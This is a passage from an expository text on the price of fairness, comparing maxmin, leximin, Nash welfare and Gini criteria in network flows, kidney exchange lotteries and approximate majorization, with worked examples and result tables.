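Under maxmin, the n − k + 1 flows on each link share it equally, so each flow gets 1/(n − k + 1). The total is n/(n − k + 1), which is n/(k(n − k + 1)) of the largest possible total. This fraction is smallest when k is (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)². Under Nash welfare, each long flow gets 1/n and each short flow gets k/n. The total is 1/k + (k − 1)/n of the largest possible total. This fraction is smallest when k is √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

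The number of links must be an integer, but √n usually isn't. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), an anonymous manuscript, corrects the Nash formula for this and gives the exact maximum price of fairness for every n.

| People | Highest price of maxmin | Highest price of Nash welfare (2011 formula) | Highest price of Nash welfare (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
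| 3 | 25% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 64% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81% | 81% |

The two-link network is therefore the worst case for three people under both criteria. Nash welfare has a lower price of fairness than maxmin for every group size in the table, but for large groups the difference is small compared with the price itself.

The 2011 formula depends on the assumption of equal maximums. Suppose ten people share time on a machine that produces 1,000 units an hour for one of them and 1 for each of the others. Nash welfare gives each person a tenth of the time, so total output falls from 1,000 to 100.9 units an hour, a loss of about 90%. The formula would allow a loss of at most 47%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that, when the maximums may differ, the largest possible loss falls short of 100% by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n.

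Bertsimas and colleagues avoid an even larger loss under maxmin by first dividing each person's amount by the most that person could get. Without this step, maxmin would equalise the ten people's output at about 0.11 units each and lose 99.9% of the total. These are worst cases, and the loss in an ordinary problem can be far smaller.

### Kidney exchange

Some versions of the kidney exchange problem have a least-majorized allocation and others do not. Many patients who need a kidney have a willing but incompatible donor. An exchange programme arranges for two such patient-donor pairs to swap donors, or for three to swap in a ring. It can also start a chain with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

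Kidney exchange programmes usually choose the plan with the most transplants, but several plans often tie. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, object that the software's arbitrary choice among them then determines which patients are included. They propose a lottery over the tied plans, which gives each patient-donor pair a probability of inclusion. The allocation is the list of these probabilities.

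In kidney exchange, if swaps can only involve two patient-donor pairs at a time, all the criteria choose the same lottery. Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proved in 2005 that the leximin lottery is least-majorized among lotteries over the plans with the most transplants. As with yes-or-no preferences, this holds because the maximum number of pairs in a group that swaps can include has diminishing returns as the group grows.

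The criteria can disagree when three pairs can exchange in a ring. Chang and colleagues give two examples. In the first, either pairs 1 and 2 swap or pairs 2, 3 and 4 form a ring, because pair 2 cannot do both. In the second, which has seven pairs, either three pairs form one ring, or two of those three each form a ring with two other pairs, which includes six pairs and leaves out only the third member of the original ring.

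| Criterion | Four pairs: lowest probability | Four pairs: expected number included | Seven pairs: lowest probability | Seven pairs: expected number included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin and leximin | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 4.5 |
| Gini index | 1/2 | 2.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Nash welfare | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1/5 | 5.4 |
| Largest total | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

By the Gini index, the leximin allocation is more equal in the first example, but the allocation with the largest total is slightly more equal in the second. In the second example, always choosing the larger plan gives six pairs a certain place and the seventh no chance, for an index of 0.143. Tossing a coin gives two pairs a certain place and the other five an even chance, for an index of 0.159.

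Chang and colleagues write that all concave criteria agree if every plan includes the same number of pairs. Their formal result also requires diminishing returns, and this condition cannot be dropped. Suppose there are six pairs and three possible rings, HAB, HAC and HDE. Pair H is in all of them, so only one can go ahead, and every plan includes three pairs. Leximin and the Gini index choose the ring HDE with probability 1/3, Nash welfare with probability 2/5 and the variance with probability 3/7. (The other two rings share the remaining probability equally.)

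Chang and colleagues also tested lotteries on 25 cases built from the records of a US exchange programme, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation. Each case had 200 patient-donor pairs and 10 altruistic donors. They compared three ways of choosing a plan: a standard optimisation program, the same program with its variables and constraints in random order, and a leximin lottery. The experiments did not include Nash welfare or the Gini index, so they test the value of a fair lottery, not the choice between criteria.

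When all three methods had to include the largest possible number of pairs, with rings of up to three and chains of any length, the leximin lottery gave about a one-in-five chance to pairs that the standard program almost never included. The lottery took about ten seconds per case to compute on a laptop. Random ordering did nearly as well, although leximin still moved 2.7% of the total probability from the more fortunate pairs to the less fortunate ones.

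Some pairs belong to no plan of the largest size, so any plan that includes one of them is smaller. Chang and colleagues prove that, with rings of up to three, every pair that belongs to some swap or ring is in a plan with at most three fewer pairs than the largest. In about half of the test cases, giving every such pair a chance reduced the plan by at most one pair. The largest plans included 47 pairs on average, so these losses were small compared with the worst cases in the price-of-fairness table.

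They then simulated a programme in which a new batch of pairs arrived every 30 days. They used the 25 cases as batches in 30 random orders and gave priority to some pairs according to medical factors and waiting time. The table shows the results when only two-way swaps were allowed. The waiting times are in 30-day periods and cover only the pairs that eventually found a match.

| Method | Pairs matched | Average wait | Wait at the 90th percentile |
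|---|---|---|---|
| Standard program | 1,243.5 | 3.71 | 11.10 |
| Random ordering | 1,243.5 | 3.53 | 10.43 |
| Leximin lottery | 1,243.4 | 3.52 | 10.43 |

The leximin lottery shortened the average wait by about six days and the wait at the 90th percentile by about 20 days, with practically no loss of matches. Random ordering achieved almost the same results. A pair that is unlucky in one round gets another chance in the next, so the exact probabilities in any single round matter less.

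### Approximate agreement

When no least-majorized allocation exists, an allocation can still come close to being one. To measure how close, we divide each of its running totals by the highest that any feasible allocation reaches at the same position, and take the smallest of these fractions. In the two-link network, the highest possible running totals are 1/2, 1 and 2, but no single allocation reaches all three.

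| Allocation | Poorest flow | Two poorest | All three | Smallest fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Nash welfare: (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | 67% | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| Compromise: (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The compromise reaches at least 80% of the best score on every sum of u(amount) where u is increasing and concave and u(0) is zero. Multiplying its amounts by 1.25 gives (0.5, 0.75, 0.75), which has running totals at least as high as those of any feasible allocation, so its score is at least as high as the best feasible one. Because u is concave and u(0) is zero, reducing these amounts by a fifth to get back to the compromise lowers the score by at most a fifth.

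Such a compromise exists in every convex problem with amounts of zero or more, but it can be weak. One way to construct it is to find, for each k from 1 to n, the feasible allocation that gives the k poorest people the largest combined amount, and then average these n allocations. For every k, the k poorest people in the average together have at least 1/n of the largest amount possible. Sometimes no compromise can guarantee much more than this. If two people can have (0.01, 0.01), (0, 1) or any mixture of the two, the best compromise guarantees only about 50% of the largest amount possible for every k.

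*Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* (Bai, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) cites a stronger general guarantee by Ashish Goel and Adam Meyerson. The shortfall factor (2 if the guarantee is 50%) grows at most with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest possible total and n times the largest possible minimum, where n is the number of people. If that ratio is very large, the guarantee is no better than the simple average's. The paper also constructs a problem without diminishing returns in which the factor has to grow in proportion to n.

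Bai and colleagues study a funder that cannot observe the quality of the proposals it receives. An intermediary, such as whoever designs the review form, knows the quality and decides how much to reveal. Revealing everything lets the funder pick narrow winners among nearly equal proposals, while revealing too little makes it choose poorly. Bai and colleagues assume that the limits on funding have diminishing returns and that the funder acts on slightly rounded estimates of quality. They show that the intermediary can then keep the shortfall factor to roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible quality, however many proposals there are. Earlier work had shown that no fixed factor is possible, even when the funder selects a single proposal.
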